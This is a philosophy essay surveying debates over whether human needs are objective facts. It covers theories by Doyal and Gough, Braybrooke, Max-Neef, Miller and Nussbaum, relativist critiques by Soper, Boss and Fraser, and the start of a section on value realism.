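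Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, shows that grammar matters more than this suggests. An evil king ordering Tom's execution can say that Tom needs to be executed, but it would be bizarre for him to say that Tom *has a need* to be executed. If Tom is a heroin addict in withdrawal, his doctor would deny that he needs to take heroin but might well say that he has a need to. And the noise in a factory may need to be kept below 80 decibels, but the noise does not have a need to be kept quiet.

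Shaw explains these cases by comparing "need" with "seem" and "want". "Tom seems to be sleeping" describes a whole situation, and we can rephrase it as "it seems that Tom is sleeping". "Tom wants to sleep" attributes something to Tom, and we can't rephrase it that way. "Needs to" can work like "seems". The king means that it needs to be the case that Tom is executed, and the standard is his own decree. "Has a need to" works only like "wants", so the standard has to come from Tom.

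Usually that standard is Tom's welfare. If he merely wants a nose job, it sounds false to say he has a need for one. The claim sounds more natural if his nose has tormented him for years. Shaw concludes that listeners give priority to welfare by default, though a strong enough desire can displace it.

This partly vindicates Wiggins, because some statements of need do direct listeners towards what is good for the person. Shaw leaves open whether the word has two meanings, but neither answer does much damage to the sceptics' view. A houseplant needs water in Shaw's sense, yet Shaw thinks you do not wrong it by letting it dry out. As with the tapeworm, the need gives us a moral reason only if the one that has it matters, and Barry would attribute the reason to that fact.

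It would also be risky to base a moral theory on an English idiom. The University of Edinburgh's *Guy Fletcher* (2016) reports that philosophers discussing Fletcher's paper at a seminar noted that talk of needs works differently in French, German and Chinese.

### Are needs a special moral category?

Fletcher thinks the single meaning is compatible with a moderate theory, on which some needs matter morally and others don't. He argues against the more ambitious theory of Gillian Brock and Soran Reader, who hold that need is a fundamental moral idea that we cannot reduce to values, rules or virtues.

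Fletcher thinks "Ruth needs insulin" more plausibly means that Ruth will be harmed without insulin than that morality requires her to have it. If it meant that morality requires it, "because she needed it" could not justify giving her insulin, since it would only repeat that someone ought to. It would also follow that an unconscious, dehydrated person whom nobody can reach does not need water, because nobody has a duty to bring it. But if the statement is about harm, we could simply talk about harm, so Fletcher concludes that "we don't need needs-talk".

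Fletcher's reduction assumes that we can explain harm without mentioning needs, but McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi explain harm in terms of need. If they are right, at least about biological harm, the reduction is circular. Even if Fletcher is right, needs could still be a useful category, just as "poison" is a useful label even though we can define it in terms of harm.

Brandon worries that calling something a need can hide the end it serves. In the late 1960s Wiggins was appalled by plans for motorways around London, which would have transformed many people's lives for what he considered a lesser benefit to others. When planners say that "we need" more motorways, Wiggins can answer that nobody will be seriously harmed without them. Brandon would rather ask what the motorways are for. The planners probably mean that people need them to go on living roughly as they do now. That might be true, and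 if so, everyone can discuss whether continuing to live that way is worth the damage the motorways would do.

Brandon's approach seems better for public debate, partly because a strict standard of need can also be used against the needy. King Lear does not need a hundred knights to survive, and an official who keeps asking "do you really need that?" can reduce almost any claim to what survival requires. If the official has to ask what the knights are for, Lear can at least reply that he needs them to live with the dignity of a former king.

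### Derivative needs can still be facts

A need can be derivative without being subjective, though people often assume otherwise. It is derivative if its importance comes from something else, and subjective if whether a person has it depends on what that person thinks or wants. Brandon, a sceptic, distinguishes the two. For example, water in Denver needs to reach 202°F to boil. The water needs this only for a particular end, but the need is still a plain fact.

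The philosopher of education R. F. Dearden thought that teachers need another £300 only if it would be good for them to get it. Brandon disagrees. If it would take another £300 for teachers to catch up with another badly paid group, then they need the money for that purpose, even if nobody thinks catching up is worthwhile. Someone makes an evaluation when they use that need as a reason to pay the teachers.

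Something can also be subjective without being derivative. If Ruth enjoys Bach for his own sake, her enjoyment does not get its importance from any further end, but whether she enjoys him depends entirely on her state of mind.

Brandon does think that the *importance* of needs rests on our own valuing, but that conclusion requires an extra premise about ends. He says that nature no more requires him to survive in good health than to like Bach, and that "fundamental and universally shared evaluations are no less evaluations for all that". He is right about shared evaluations, but an evaluation can be objective if there are true values. Someone who believes that Ruth's death would be bad, regardless of what anyone thinks, can accept Barry's revised argument and still hold that her claim to insulin is objective.

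If Barry is right about where needs get their force, how much a need matters is exactly as objective as the end it serves. Whether Ruth needs insulin to stay alive does not depend on whether staying alive is good. But nobody could settle a dispute about values just by pointing to a need. Ruth and her brother both know that she needs insulin to live, and they disagree about whether the fast is worth the danger.

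## The view that every human life has the same basic requirements

Ruth and her brother disagree about the fast, but she can't keep it, and he can't argue against it, unless they are alive and able to think. Everyone may therefore have to care about staying alive and being able to think. Doyal and Gough (1991) used this idea in *A theory of human need* to argue that all human beings have objective needs for health and autonomy. They wanted a list of needs that did not rely on any one culture's values, so that people could judge how well any society treats its members.

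### From serious harm to clean water

Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone grows up in some culture and acts in it to some extent. So everyone has an interest in taking part in some form of life without serious and arbitrary limits.
2. A person suffers serious harm when something fundamentally disables her in pursuing her own vision of the good, or in other words stops her from taking part.
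3. Nobody can take part in any form of life without a living, working body and the mental ability to deliberate and choose. Everyone therefore needs physical health and autonomy.
4. Some features of goods, activities and relationships improve health or autonomy in every culture. These features are "intermediate needs".
5. Local conditions determine which particular things have those features, and researchers can measure how many people go without them.

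Harm in this sense differs from unhappiness, since a person can be contented but badly disabled, or anxious but able to manage well. The third step comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people can act and be responsible only if they have the physical and mental capacity to do so.

"Autonomy" here requires a person to be able to form aims, have enough confidence to act on them, understand what stands in her way and take responsibility for what she does, which is much less than independence of mind. Doyal and Gough think this depends on her mental health, whether someone has taught her how her culture works, and whether she has any opportunity to do things that matter in it. Severe depression can therefore take away a person's autonomy even in a free country. Gough adds that depressed people in very different cultures suffer from hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy, though their neighbours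 may explain the condition in incompatible ways.

A hypothetical village that draws its drinking water from a contaminated well shows how the levels fit together. Many villagers get diarrhoea from the water, so adults miss the harvest, children miss school, and they can't take part in the life of the village. They need clean water even if the local healer blames a curse. A deeper well, a filter or a habit of boiling the water would each be a satisfier. A suitable indicator would be the share of households whose water passes a test for bacteria. If we accept that being too ill to take part is a harm, doctors and engineers can settle the remaining questions.

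Six of the eleven intermediate needs mainly serve health: food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, safe surroundings, health care, and safe birth control and childbearing. The other five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. Doyal and Gough base the list on scientific knowledge about what causes health and autonomy, and on anthropologists' knowledge of how different peoples live. They expect the list to change as knowledge grows. In 1800, for example, nobody could have explained why clear water could be deadly.

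Doyal and Gough also want the people concerned to have a say. An engineer may know how deep to dig a well, but the women who fetch the water know which path is dangerous at night. Gough admits that they have not worked out exactly how to reconcile these two kinds of knowledge.

### How much is enough?

Doyal and Gough set the standard for health and autonomy at an optimum. They set the standard for an intermediate need, such as water, at the smallest amount that produces that optimum, which they call the "minopt". Suppose villagers with 10 litres of clean water a day lose 30 days a year to illness, those with 30 litres lose 10 days, and those with 50 litres or more lose 5. The minopt is about 50 litres. A villager may want 200 litres so that she can water her roses, but she doesn't need the extra water. In reality the benefits probably shrink gradually, so someone would have to decide when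 a further gain in health was too small to count.

The optimum is harder to find. Gough explains that in practice they used the best results any society had achieved, which in the late 1980s meant Sweden's. For poorer countries they used the best results at a similar level of development, which meant Costa Rica's for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka's for poor ones.

Paul Wetherly objected that this makes needs relative to a period of history. Gough replied that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space", because at any one time the best available knowledge applies everywhere. This reply works well for knowledge, but less well for the benchmark. If Sweden's health had got worse in the 1990s, people would not have needed any less. Sri Lanka's results showed what a poor country could manage, which may be less than its people needed. Gough concedes that the practical measure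 is hardly the independent standard the theory started with.

### From needs to duties

Barry would ask why anyone else should care whether Ruth can take part in society. Doyal and Gough can answer without showing that her ends are good. Every social group expects its members to carry out certain duties. It makes no sense to give someone a duty she can't carry out, so the group must make sure Ruth has what she needs to carry out hers. If her town expects her to earn a living, pay taxes and look after her children, it owes her insulin. In a large society people owe this to strangers too, and Gough thinks only the state can guarantee it.

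The last step of this argument is doubtful. If Ruth can't pay taxes without insulin, the town must either help her get insulin or stop expecting taxes from her. It could stop expecting taxes and let her die without being inconsistent. The argument also gives little reason to help a newborn baby or someone with severe dementia, who has no duties. Most of us think the town should help Ruth because her life matters, whether or not anybody expects anything of her.

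### Braybrooke, Max-Neef and Miller

David Braybrooke also derives needs from what people do in society, but he specifies the roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers something a basic need if a person without it could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. He calls these "course-of-life" needs because people typically have them at some point in their lives. He contrasts them with "adventitious" needs, which come with a particular project, such as a climber's need for rope.

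Braybrooke's list includes food, water, exercise and rest, but also companionship, education, social recognition, recreation, sexual activity and not being continually frightened. Because not everyone becomes a parent, he considers what people need to have a real choice about becoming one. It is easier to check whether something belongs on the list by using his four roles than by using the vaguer idea of participation. But two of the roles, householder and worker, fit life in a modern town better than life in a hunter-gatherer band.

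The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef and his colleagues propose nine needs in the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Human Scale Development* (1989): subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Food and shelter are not on the list because Max-Neef treats them as satisfiers, or ways of meeting a need, in this case subsistence. He holds that the nine needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that cultures differ in the satisfiers they choose.

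Satisfiers can also be better or worse, as Des Gasper explains in the handbook entry *Needs*. A "synergistic" satisfier meets several needs at once. Breastfeeding, for example, can give a baby food, protection and affection. An "inhibiting" satisfier meets one need but hinders others, as when overprotective parents keep a child safe but never let her decide anything. A "pseudo-satisfier", such as a status symbol, gives only fleeting satisfaction. A "violator" completely fails to meet the need it is supposed to meet, as when an arms race leaves both sides in more danger. If Max-Neef is right, a society can be attached to a practice and still be wrong about whether it meets anyone's needs.

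However, Max-Neef and his colleagues are less sure that needs are universal than their slogan suggests, and they admit that there is too little evidence to be certain. They think seven of the needs are as old as *Homo habilis*, an early human species, but that the need for identity probably came later and the need for freedom much later still. They also expect a need for transcendence to become universal one day. If so, needs are not the same in all periods. It would also be hard to find a culture that counted against the list. The same satisfier can meet different needs in different places, so one could probably find a need that is served by whatever people do.

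Miller, by contrast, thinks needs themselves vary somewhat between societies. In his view, a person is harmed if she can't live a minimally decent life in her own society. Basic needs are what a decent life requires in any society, and societal needs are the larger set of things it requires in a particular one. Food is a basic need, and literacy is a societal need in any technologically advanced society. Doyal and Gough could instead say that everyone needs an appropriate education, and that in some places this has to include learning to read.

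Miller denies that this variation makes needs less objective. That seems right about literacy, because a woman who can't read a bus timetable or a contract is worse off in a modern city even if she doesn't value reading. But suppose that in some society a family is shamed unless it pays a large dowry. A poor family might suffer without the money. Whether it needs a dowry or a society with different customs depends on whether we accept the local idea of decency.

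### Needs or capabilities?

From the late 1980s policy-makers talked less about needs and more about capabilities, largely because of the economist Amartya Sen. Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, "functionings". A capability is a real option to have a functioning. When Ruth fasts, she may be as hungry as a man who has no food, but unlike him she has the capability to eat.

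Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, finds three complaints in Sen's case against needs: that needs are only means to a rather low standard of living, that meeting people's needs treats them as passive recipients, and that lists of needs ignore differences in what people can do with the same resources. For example, two villagers may get the same ration of rice, but the one with intestinal parasites gets much less nourishment from it. Sen also worried that focusing on minimum requirements would make people less opposed to inequality in general.

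Some of these criticisms were fair to the basic needs programmes of the 1970s, which often set target amounts of food, water and clothing and delivered them from above. But Reader (2006), in *Does a Basic Needs Approach Require Capabilities?*, argues that the basic needs approach can meet all the criticisms and was displaced too hastily. Companionship and social recognition, which Braybrooke counts as needs, are not commodities that an official could hand out.

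Fardell replies to Sen by distinguishing two ways of being necessary. Something can be necessary as a means, as a pump can be for getting water, or as a part, as a goalkeeper is of a football team. If friendship is a necessary part of a good life, people need it even if it is not a means to anything else. They can also need to do things and to have the freedom to do them. On this account, people can have different needs. Fardell uses the philosopher James Griffin's example of someone so prone to anxiety that striving for great accomplishments would make her life worse. She doesn't need accomplishment, though other people may.

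Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capabilities approach, lists ten "central" capabilities that every government should secure up to some threshold. They are life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses, imagination and thought (which she counts as one), emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. She holds that more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Fardell observes that this amounts to saying people need all ten, and Nussbaum herself writes of "the need for one of them".

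Fardell seems right that many capabilities are also needs. The idea of need helps to pick out the capabilities that matter, since some, such as being able to buy a sports car, are hardly important. Thinking about capabilities, in turn, reminds us to leave people free to refuse what they need, a point Gough accepts that his own theory underplays. But choice is not always worth protecting. When engineers bring clean water to a village, they have no reason to keep a contaminated well open so that people can choose between the two.

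However, Fardell's defence makes it harder to argue that needs are more objective than values. Doyal and Gough ask what a person must have to pursue *any* vision of the good, whereas Fardell asks what a person must have for their life to be good, which nobody can answer without a view about good lives. Nussbaum similarly relies on the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. In *The Foundations of Capability Theory. Comparing Nussbaum and Gewirth*, Claassen and Düwell (2013) sympathise with her approach but argue that this idea can't determine what belongs on the list.

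### Why the lists overlap

| Requirement | Doyal and Gough | Braybrooke | Max-Neef | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | Yes | Yes | As satisfiers of subsistence | Under bodily health |
| Physical safety | Yes | As freedom from harassment | As protection | Under bodily integrity |
| Close relationships | Yes | As companionship | As affection | Under emotions and affiliation |
| Learning | As education | As education | As understanding | Under senses, imagination and thought |
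| Freedom to choose | As autonomy | Not listed, though he wants people to have a choice of roles | As freedom | As practical reason |
| Economic security | Yes | No | As a satisfier of protection | As material control over one's environment |
| Recreation | No | Yes | As idleness | As play |
| Sex | No | Yes | As a satisfier of affection | Under bodily integrity |
| Relations with other species | No | No | As a satisfier of affection | Yes |

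Food and water, safety, close relationships and learning appear in some form on all four lists. This overlap would be good evidence that the authors had found something real if they had worked separately, and to some extent they did. Gough reports that he and Doyal finished their book without knowing Nussbaum's first article on the subject, and that she wrote her later work without knowing theirs. He and Doyal also started from Kant, while Nussbaum started from Aristotle.

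But Doyal and Gough took the term "satisfier" from Max-Neef and part of their account of society from Braybrooke, who had compiled his list partly from earlier ones. Their theory also matches Nussbaum's list less closely than it seems to. Gough's own comparison places "senses, imagination, thought" beside five different items from his theory, and with labels that broad, some match is hard to avoid. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, Soper notes that the more a theory keeps to basic goals, the less it offends relativists.

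These writers may also agree because they are academics with similar ideas about a decent life. Nussbaum revised her list after discussions in India, but Roberto Gargarella objected that India and the United States do not represent the rest of the world. Gough thinks Nussbaum never systematically tested the list against the values of poor people.

The overlap therefore adds little to the case that food and water are basic requirements, because what happens to people who go without them is much better evidence. Studies of people who lack close relationships or learning would also be more convincing than agreement among philosophers' lists.

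### Wants shrunk by deprivation

Many of these writers distrust people's answers about what they want, mainly because deprivation can shrink those wants. Suppose the women of the village have drunk from the contaminated well all their lives, and every child they know is often ill. If a survey asked whether they were satisfied with their water, many might say yes and mean it. Philosophers call wants like these adaptive preferences. People stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so a government that relied on such surveys might spend the least on people who had learned to expect little. In a paper on climate change, Gough gives adaptive preferences as one reason to base policy on needs.

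This idea would be easy to abuse. If we assume that anyone who disagrees with the list must have adapted to deprivation, nothing anyone says can count against the list. A monk has trained himself to want very little, but we don't usually conclude that he is deprived.

Nussbaum suggests ways to tell these cases apart. She thinks people's judgements are more reliable when others respect them as equals, nobody is intimidating them, they can learn about the world and they are not desperately poor. She also claims that people who have gained a capability don't want to lose it. Some women return to wearing the veil, for example, but they rarely want the law to force every woman to wear one. The monk's modest wants pass this test if he knows what life is like outside the monastery and is free to leave. The village women's satisfaction with their well would pass if they asked for the old well back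 after a year of clean water, but it is hard to imagine them doing so.

This test is sensible, but it relies on value judgements. Nussbaum admits that education and equal respect also shape what people desire. If a school taught a woman from a strict religious community to compare ways of life, she might think it had corrupted her judgement, while Nussbaum would probably think the school had improved it.

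### The monk, the warrior and the clerk

Doyal and Gough's argument depends on the claim that health and autonomy are preconditions of any form of life. A monk who has vowed poverty, chastity and obedience, a warrior who hopes to die gloriously at 25, and a clerk who is looking forward to his pension all have to eat, drink and understand what other people expect of them. The monk can't keep the rule of his order if he is delirious, the warrior can't fight if he has dysentery, and the clerk can't do his job if he is too depressed to get out of bed. So far the argument doesn't favour any of these ways of life, but it is enough to show that poisoning these people's water would be wrong.

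It is harder to say neutrally how much health they need. Losing a leg would end the warrior's career but might hardly affect the clerk's. The clerk needs to be able to read, but the warrior may not. If harm means being unable to take part in one's own way of life, then what counts as harm depends partly on that way of life. Doyal and Gough avoid this problem by setting one high standard for everyone, but the warrior could reply that he never wanted to live as long as people do in Sweden.

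Some of the intermediate needs fit the monk badly. He has no use for birth control, and if he becomes a hermit he may do without close relationships too. Gough explains that sex is not on the list because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it. By the same rule, close relationships should apparently come off the list. If Doyal and Gough relaxed the rule and counted whatever most people need, they might have to add sex.

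Defenders of the longer list could answer that people have these needs before they choose a way of life. Nobody knows whether a small child will become a monk, a warrior or a clerk, so the child needs whatever will keep all those lives possible, including an education, a healthy body and somebody to love. This is probably the best defence of the list, but it assumes that children ought to have a choice, which a society that starts training its warriors at the age of seven does not accept.

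Doyal and Gough also recognise a need for "critical autonomy", the ability to compare one's own culture's rules with others, to work with other people to change them and, in the last resort, to leave. This requires political freedom. But many people have taken a full part in societies that never allowed political freedom, so it can't be a precondition of taking part. Gasper calls the inclusion of critical autonomy "over-reach", because Doyal and Gough start from avoiding harm and end up with a much richer idea of human flourishing. Gough accepts that the criticism is "well taken", though he still thinks the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy can support both parts of the theory. Ruth's religious teachers could agree that she must be well enough to live her life, and still deny that she needs the freedom to question the fast.

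## The view that cultures decide what counts as a need

Ruth's teachers could also say that people who list the freedom to question one's culture as a human need are only describing what their own culture admires. On this view, each culture decides what its members need, and no single list fits everyone.

People differ in what they say they need. Members of a Bedouin tribe might say that a minimally good life requires camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords. Young New Yorkers might name good internet access and reliable public transport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast to show how hard it would be to write one list for both groups. People in the same city disagree too. Some say they couldn't enjoy life without music or long walks in the country, and others see no value in either.

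Claims of need also change over time. Internet access, television, refrigeration and central heating were once luxuries, and many people now call them needs. This might suggest that a need is only a desire people have come to expect society to satisfy. If so, claims of need have no special moral force.

### Why leave it to cultures?

In *Needs in Political Theory*, Boss sets out the argument for this view, though he rejects it. Needs depend on harm, and what people regard as harm depends on what they regard as a normal or decent life. Cultures differ about that, and nobody can judge between them without relying on some culture's ideas. So a theorist who claims to know what all humans need is probably generalising from the people he knows. On this view, the only authority on what a person needs is the norms of her own society.

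Suppose a widower of 85 lives alone in a flat, with an alarm button round his neck and a nurse who visits twice a day. In some countries his neighbours would admire his independence, while in others both he and they would think his children had abandoned him. It seems odd to say his needs are equally well met in both cases.

Boss places Braybrooke close to this view. Braybrooke wanted to base his list of needs on something like a consensus in a particular society rather than on a theory of human nature. This would explain why his roles of householder and worker suit modern towns best.

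Soper shows why relativists distrust philosophers' lists of needs, though she is not a relativist herself. Aristotle said that some things are necessary because people cannot live, or attain the good, without them, and hardly anyone would disagree. But Soper suspects that if he had listed them, he would have included good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves.

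### Soper's dilemma

This example leads Soper to a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. Few people will dispute very general claims about needs, but such claims won't help a government decide what to provide. Specific claims are more useful but more likely to present one culture's idea of a good life as an objective need. Soper says relativists don't mind the claim that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when someone claims to know exactly what that involves.

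Suppose a town council wants to know what old people need, and gets these answers:

1. Old people need whatever a good old age requires.
2. Old people who can't look after themselves need adequate care.
3. They need a place in the household of a son or daughter.
4. They need a room of their own, a trained carer and the right to decide when they get up.

Nobody would dispute the first answer, but it wouldn't help the council. The second would help little more, because the council would still have to decide what "adequate" means. Boss points out that many lists of needs contain words like this. Doyal and Gough's, for example, includes "appropriate" education and "appropriate" health care. The third and fourth answers are specific enough for the council to act on, but many people who accept the second would reject one or the other. Depending on the country, the widower's neighbours would think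 the third answer intrusive or the fourth cold.

However, a claim can be specific without favouring any culture's values. An old woman who can't move in bed needs someone to turn her every few hours, because otherwise she may get pressure sores, which can become infected and kill her. This is far more specific than "adequate care", and it is true wherever she lives. A family looking after a bedridden parent may well not know about pressure sores, which counts against Boss's argument that a theory of needs tells us nothing beyond the obvious if it can guide us only in dire and uncontroversial cases.

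A claim of need becomes controversial when it relies on a view about how people ought to live. Specific claims often rely on such views, so Soper's dilemma is a real problem for the council, which has to decide about privacy, independence and the duties of children as well as sores.

### Fraser on who interprets needs

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser thinks the important political question is who has the power to say what people need. Her example in *Fortunes of Feminism* is homelessness. Most people agree that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter. But do they need to be left in peace beside a hot air vent, or do they need a bed in a temporary shelter, or a permanent home? If they need a home, do they also need rent subsidies, jobs, training and day care? Each further need is a means to an earlier one, and people usually disagree more the further they follow this chain.

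Fraser distinguishes struggles over whether a need is a political matter, over what would satisfy it, and over whether anyone will meet it. She complains that theories like Braybrooke's cover only the last of these. In American debates about day care, for instance, some people thought poor children needed enrichment, others that taxpayers needed mothers to come off welfare, that businesses needed more productive workers, or that women needed a larger share of income. All of them could support "day care", but they would have set up very different services.

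Fraser's most detailed example concerns women whose husbands beat them. Until the 1970s, Americans who mentioned this in public called it "wife-beating" and often treated it as a joke. Feminist activists renamed it "wife-battering" and argued that it was a political problem. They said that to be free of a violent husband, a woman needed day care, permanent housing she could afford, and a job that paid enough to support a family, as well as a temporary refuge. The activists opened shelters with no clear line between staff and residents, and many of the women who stayed there went on to counsel others.

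Some local governments later began to fund the shelters. The money came with accounting rules and professional requirements, and social workers, many of whom had never experienced such violence, increasingly ran the shelters. They tended to treat the women as clients with psychological problems, and the demands for jobs and housing gave way to concern about low self-esteem. Different people were now interpreting the women's needs, and Fraser does not suggest that anyone had discovered that the women needed self-esteem more than somewhere to live.

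This is good evidence that power affects which claims of need people accept, but it doesn't show that these claims can't be right or wrong. If women who leave a shelter with a job and a home are less likely to return to a violent husband than women who leave with higher self-esteem, the activists were right about what the women needed to get away.

Fraser (1989) partly agrees. At the end of *The Struggle over Needs*, she denies that all interpretations of people's needs are equally good, but she also denies that the best one is the one that matches what the need is really like, apart from all interpretation. She would judge an interpretation by how democratic and fair the discussion behind it was, and by whether accepting it would put some groups at a disadvantage. The second test seems to rely on the kind of fact she wanted to do without. To find out whether a group is at a disadvantage,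 we have to know what its members lack and how much it matters, which is very close to knowing what they need.

### Experts and paternalism

Doyal defends the idea of universal needs, but he admits that "need" is one of the first words that self-proclaimed authorities use to justify their power. If people need things that only experts can identify, the experts may seem entitled to run their lives. Critics therefore say that theories of need encourage paternalism, or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good.

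Fraser describes the sociologist Prudence Rains's study of pregnant teenagers in the late 1960s. In an expensive private home, social workers encouraged white girls to see their pregnancies as the result of hidden emotional problems, and most of the girls came to agree. Some concluded that they would not need contraceptives when they started dating again, since they now understood their motives. Black girls at a city-run centre got similar counselling and resisted it. When the social worker asked one of them how she had got pregnant, she replied, "Shouldn't you know?" The girls at the centre used the medical care and ignored the therapy.

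The experts in this story seem to have been wrong, or at least to have left some of the girls with a false belief about contraceptives. But we can only say so if there was a fact about what the girls needed. The story gives us reason to distrust experts on needs, but little reason to think that the experts' culture or the girls' culture decided what the girls needed.

Paternalism would be a problem even if experts were always right. The philosopher James Griffin imagines scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. The equipment would meet a need because it would improve their health, while the extension would only satisfy an informed desire. Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment. That seems right, but the scholars can need exercise and still be entitled to choose the library extension. Ruth's doctor is right that she needs insulin,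 but that doesn't entitle the doctor to inject her by force while she is competent to refuse.

### Is the disagreement only about satisfiers?

Critics of relativism usually reply that cultures share the same needs but differ in what satisfies them. Bedouin camels and the New York subway, for example, both help people get around. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, everyone may need recreation, but some people get it from music and others only from walking in the mountains.

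This explains the camels very well but the Korans less well. If we say that a Koran meets a need for education or for a spiritual life, we may just be looking for a heading broad enough to cover it. Boss thinks defenders of universal needs do this regularly. If a critic says that the list leaves something out, the defenders treat the missing item as a form of something already on the list, as one can treat religious education as a form of education. If a critic says that an item isn't universal, the defenders make it more abstract. David Copp, for example, suggests that the need for education might be one form of a more general need.

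Both moves protect the list, but people still disagree about what it requires. Two communities can agree that children need an education while one spends the school day on scripture and the other on skills that employers want. The distinction between needs and satisfiers therefore only shifts Soper's dilemma to the satisfiers, except where we can test whether a satisfier works. We can test whether turning a patient prevents sores, but it is much harder to test whether a child who has memorized the scriptures and learned no algebra has had an adequate education.

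Boss has another objection. To get from "everyone needs appropriate health care" to "Ruth needs insulin", we have to add that Ruth has diabetes. To get from "everyone needs food" to "an observant Jew needs kosher food", we have to add his religion. Boss argues that if his religion is inescapable enough to determine which food he needs, it should also be able to create needs unrelated to any universal need. By this reasoning, as by Frankfurt's, Ruth might need her fast as well as her insulin.

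One could reply that diabetes and religion matter in different ways. A sugar tablet can't do what insulin does, whatever Ruth believes, but pork would nourish the observant Jew. Out of respect for his values, we don't offer it to him. If this is right, Ruth's fast isn't necessarily a need, but some of the differences that people attribute to different satisfiers are really differences in held values.

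### Does criticising oppression presuppose universal needs?

Doyal attacks relativism more directly. Relativists usually think that a society with many ways of life is better than a dictatorship, and he asks them why. If they answer that people flourish in such a society, they need an idea of flourishing that applies everywhere, and Doyal thinks only a universal theory of need can supply one. He also thinks relativists can't explain what is wrong when people harm the vulnerable members of their own culture in the name of its purity. One of his examples is the fatwa calling for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie. Some people defended it by arguing that opposing it would be cultural imperialism.

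Soper quotes a similar argument from Doyal and Gough's book. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, drugs, sex and ignorance keep everyone content. If needs depended only on the preferences of individuals or cultures, there would be nothing wrong with that society. Gough (2014) applies the same thought to markets in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*. If markets shape people's wants, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that markets serve people well. Similarly, if a culture's norms determine what its members need, we can't use those needs to criticise the norms.

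Relativists have particular trouble explaining what people owe to those in other cultures. Boss points out that if people only have duties to meet needs within their own culture, nobody owes anything to a starving foreigner. If the duties extend to other cultures, people in a poor society with modest norms could owe help to people in a rich society with lavish ones. Members of a culture also disagree about its norms, and if an outsider asks what a young widow needs, the village elders will probably answer for her.

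These arguments show that we can't condemn oppression everywhere without a standard that applies everywhere, but that standard might not be a list of needs. Someone could condemn the fatwa because people ought to be free to write novels, which is a value. A strict relativist could also say that she condemns it only by her own culture's standards. And Doyal's argument does not answer Soper's dilemma, since a standard that is enough to condemn a death threat can still be too general to help anyone design a school.

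Soper thinks Doyal and Gough's project is politically more progressive than relativism, because people who don't care about the poor can use respect for cultural difference as an excuse. She may be right about the politics, but that wouldn't show that relativism is false.

### Needs that depend on a society and are still facts

Miller (2007), in *Human Rights, Basic Needs, and Scarcity*, accepts more of the relativists' case. He treats protection from malaria as only a satisfier for health, but he thinks a fixed home can itself be a need. Everyone needs shelter, and in most modern societies a decent life also requires a secure home. A homeless person in such a society has an unmet need even if she has adequate shelter from the weather, while a nomad may not need a fixed home at all.

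It can still be a fact that she needs a home, just as Fletcher's candidate needs her delegates, even though people made the customs and rules that create these needs. Such customs and rules are also a better explanation of how internet access became a need than a change in what people expect. Once employers and benefit offices accept only online applications, a poor New Yorker needs internet access to get an income, even if all her neighbours call it a luxury.

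Miller thinks whole societies can be mistaken about needs. He rejects defining basic needs as those that every society recognises, because a society's beliefs may be badly informed. Members of some communities believe that women can live decently without contraception or paid work, and some might even believe that foot-binding is compatible with a decent life. Where the average person dies at 45, people's idea of a decent life may have adapted to that. Miller instead looks for activities found everywhere, such as working, playing, learning and raising a family, and asks what a person must have to be able to do them all. If many women go hungry because custom keeps them from paid work, they need paid work whether or not anybody in their society thinks so.

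Miller's concept of societal needs resolves Soper's dilemma within a single society. A list of what people need in Norway can be very specific, and it doesn't matter that it reflects Norwegian customs, because nobody is applying it to the Bedouin. But to judge other societies Miller has to use his list of basic needs, and then the dilemma returns. He says that people must be able to take part in the core activities without "unreasonable costs", and cultures disagree about which costs are reasonable. Oberman (2013) argues in *Beyond Sectarianism?* that Miller's theory fails Miller's own test, which was to justify human rights without relying on reasons that people from non-liberal societies should find objectionable.

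### Letting people settle the details

Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, thinks that people in need should help decide what their needs are and how to meet them. Doyal calls for a "dual strategy" that combines state planning with political democracy. In the town with the ageing population, nurses could tell the council how often to turn a bedridden patient, and old people and their families could decide whether to spend the money on a nursing home or on paying relatives to provide care.

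This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because that charge holds only if outsiders have to make the decisions. Fraser would go further and turn justified claims of need into legal rights, partly so that people don't depend on the goodwill of officials.

It answers Soper less completely. "Everyone should have a fair say" is as general as "everyone needs adequate care". If the council adds that a young widow's vote counts as much as an elder's, it relies on a value that some cultures reject. The same dilemma now applies to how people should decide what they need. The council is still better off than before, because it can build a nursing home without claiming that old people everywhere need one. But bedridden patients would still get sores if the town voted fairly to stop turning them.

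## The view that values are no less objective than needs

Value realists accept that needs are facts and hold that there are facts about value too. If a town voted to stop turning its bedridden patients, the patients would still get sores, and leaving them in pain would presumably still be bad. So some values may be as independent of people's opinions as needs are. Some other philosophers think needs guide a rational person only through what she values, and others think the things a person values most can themselves be needs.

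### The argument from disagreement

The best-known objection to value realism starts from the fact that people disagree about values. J. L. Mackie gave a version of it in 1977, which goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about values widely and persistently, even when they agree about everything else.
2. If there were truths about value that people could detect, informed and careful people would mostly come to agree about them.
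3. We can explain the disagreement better by supposing that people's values come from their ways of life. Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. So there are probably no truths about value for anyone to detect.

People also disagree about medicine. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the early 1980s two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium, and many specialists didn't believe them. Many ulcer patients had needed antibiotics all along, and nobody concluded from the disagreement that there was no fact about what these patients needed.

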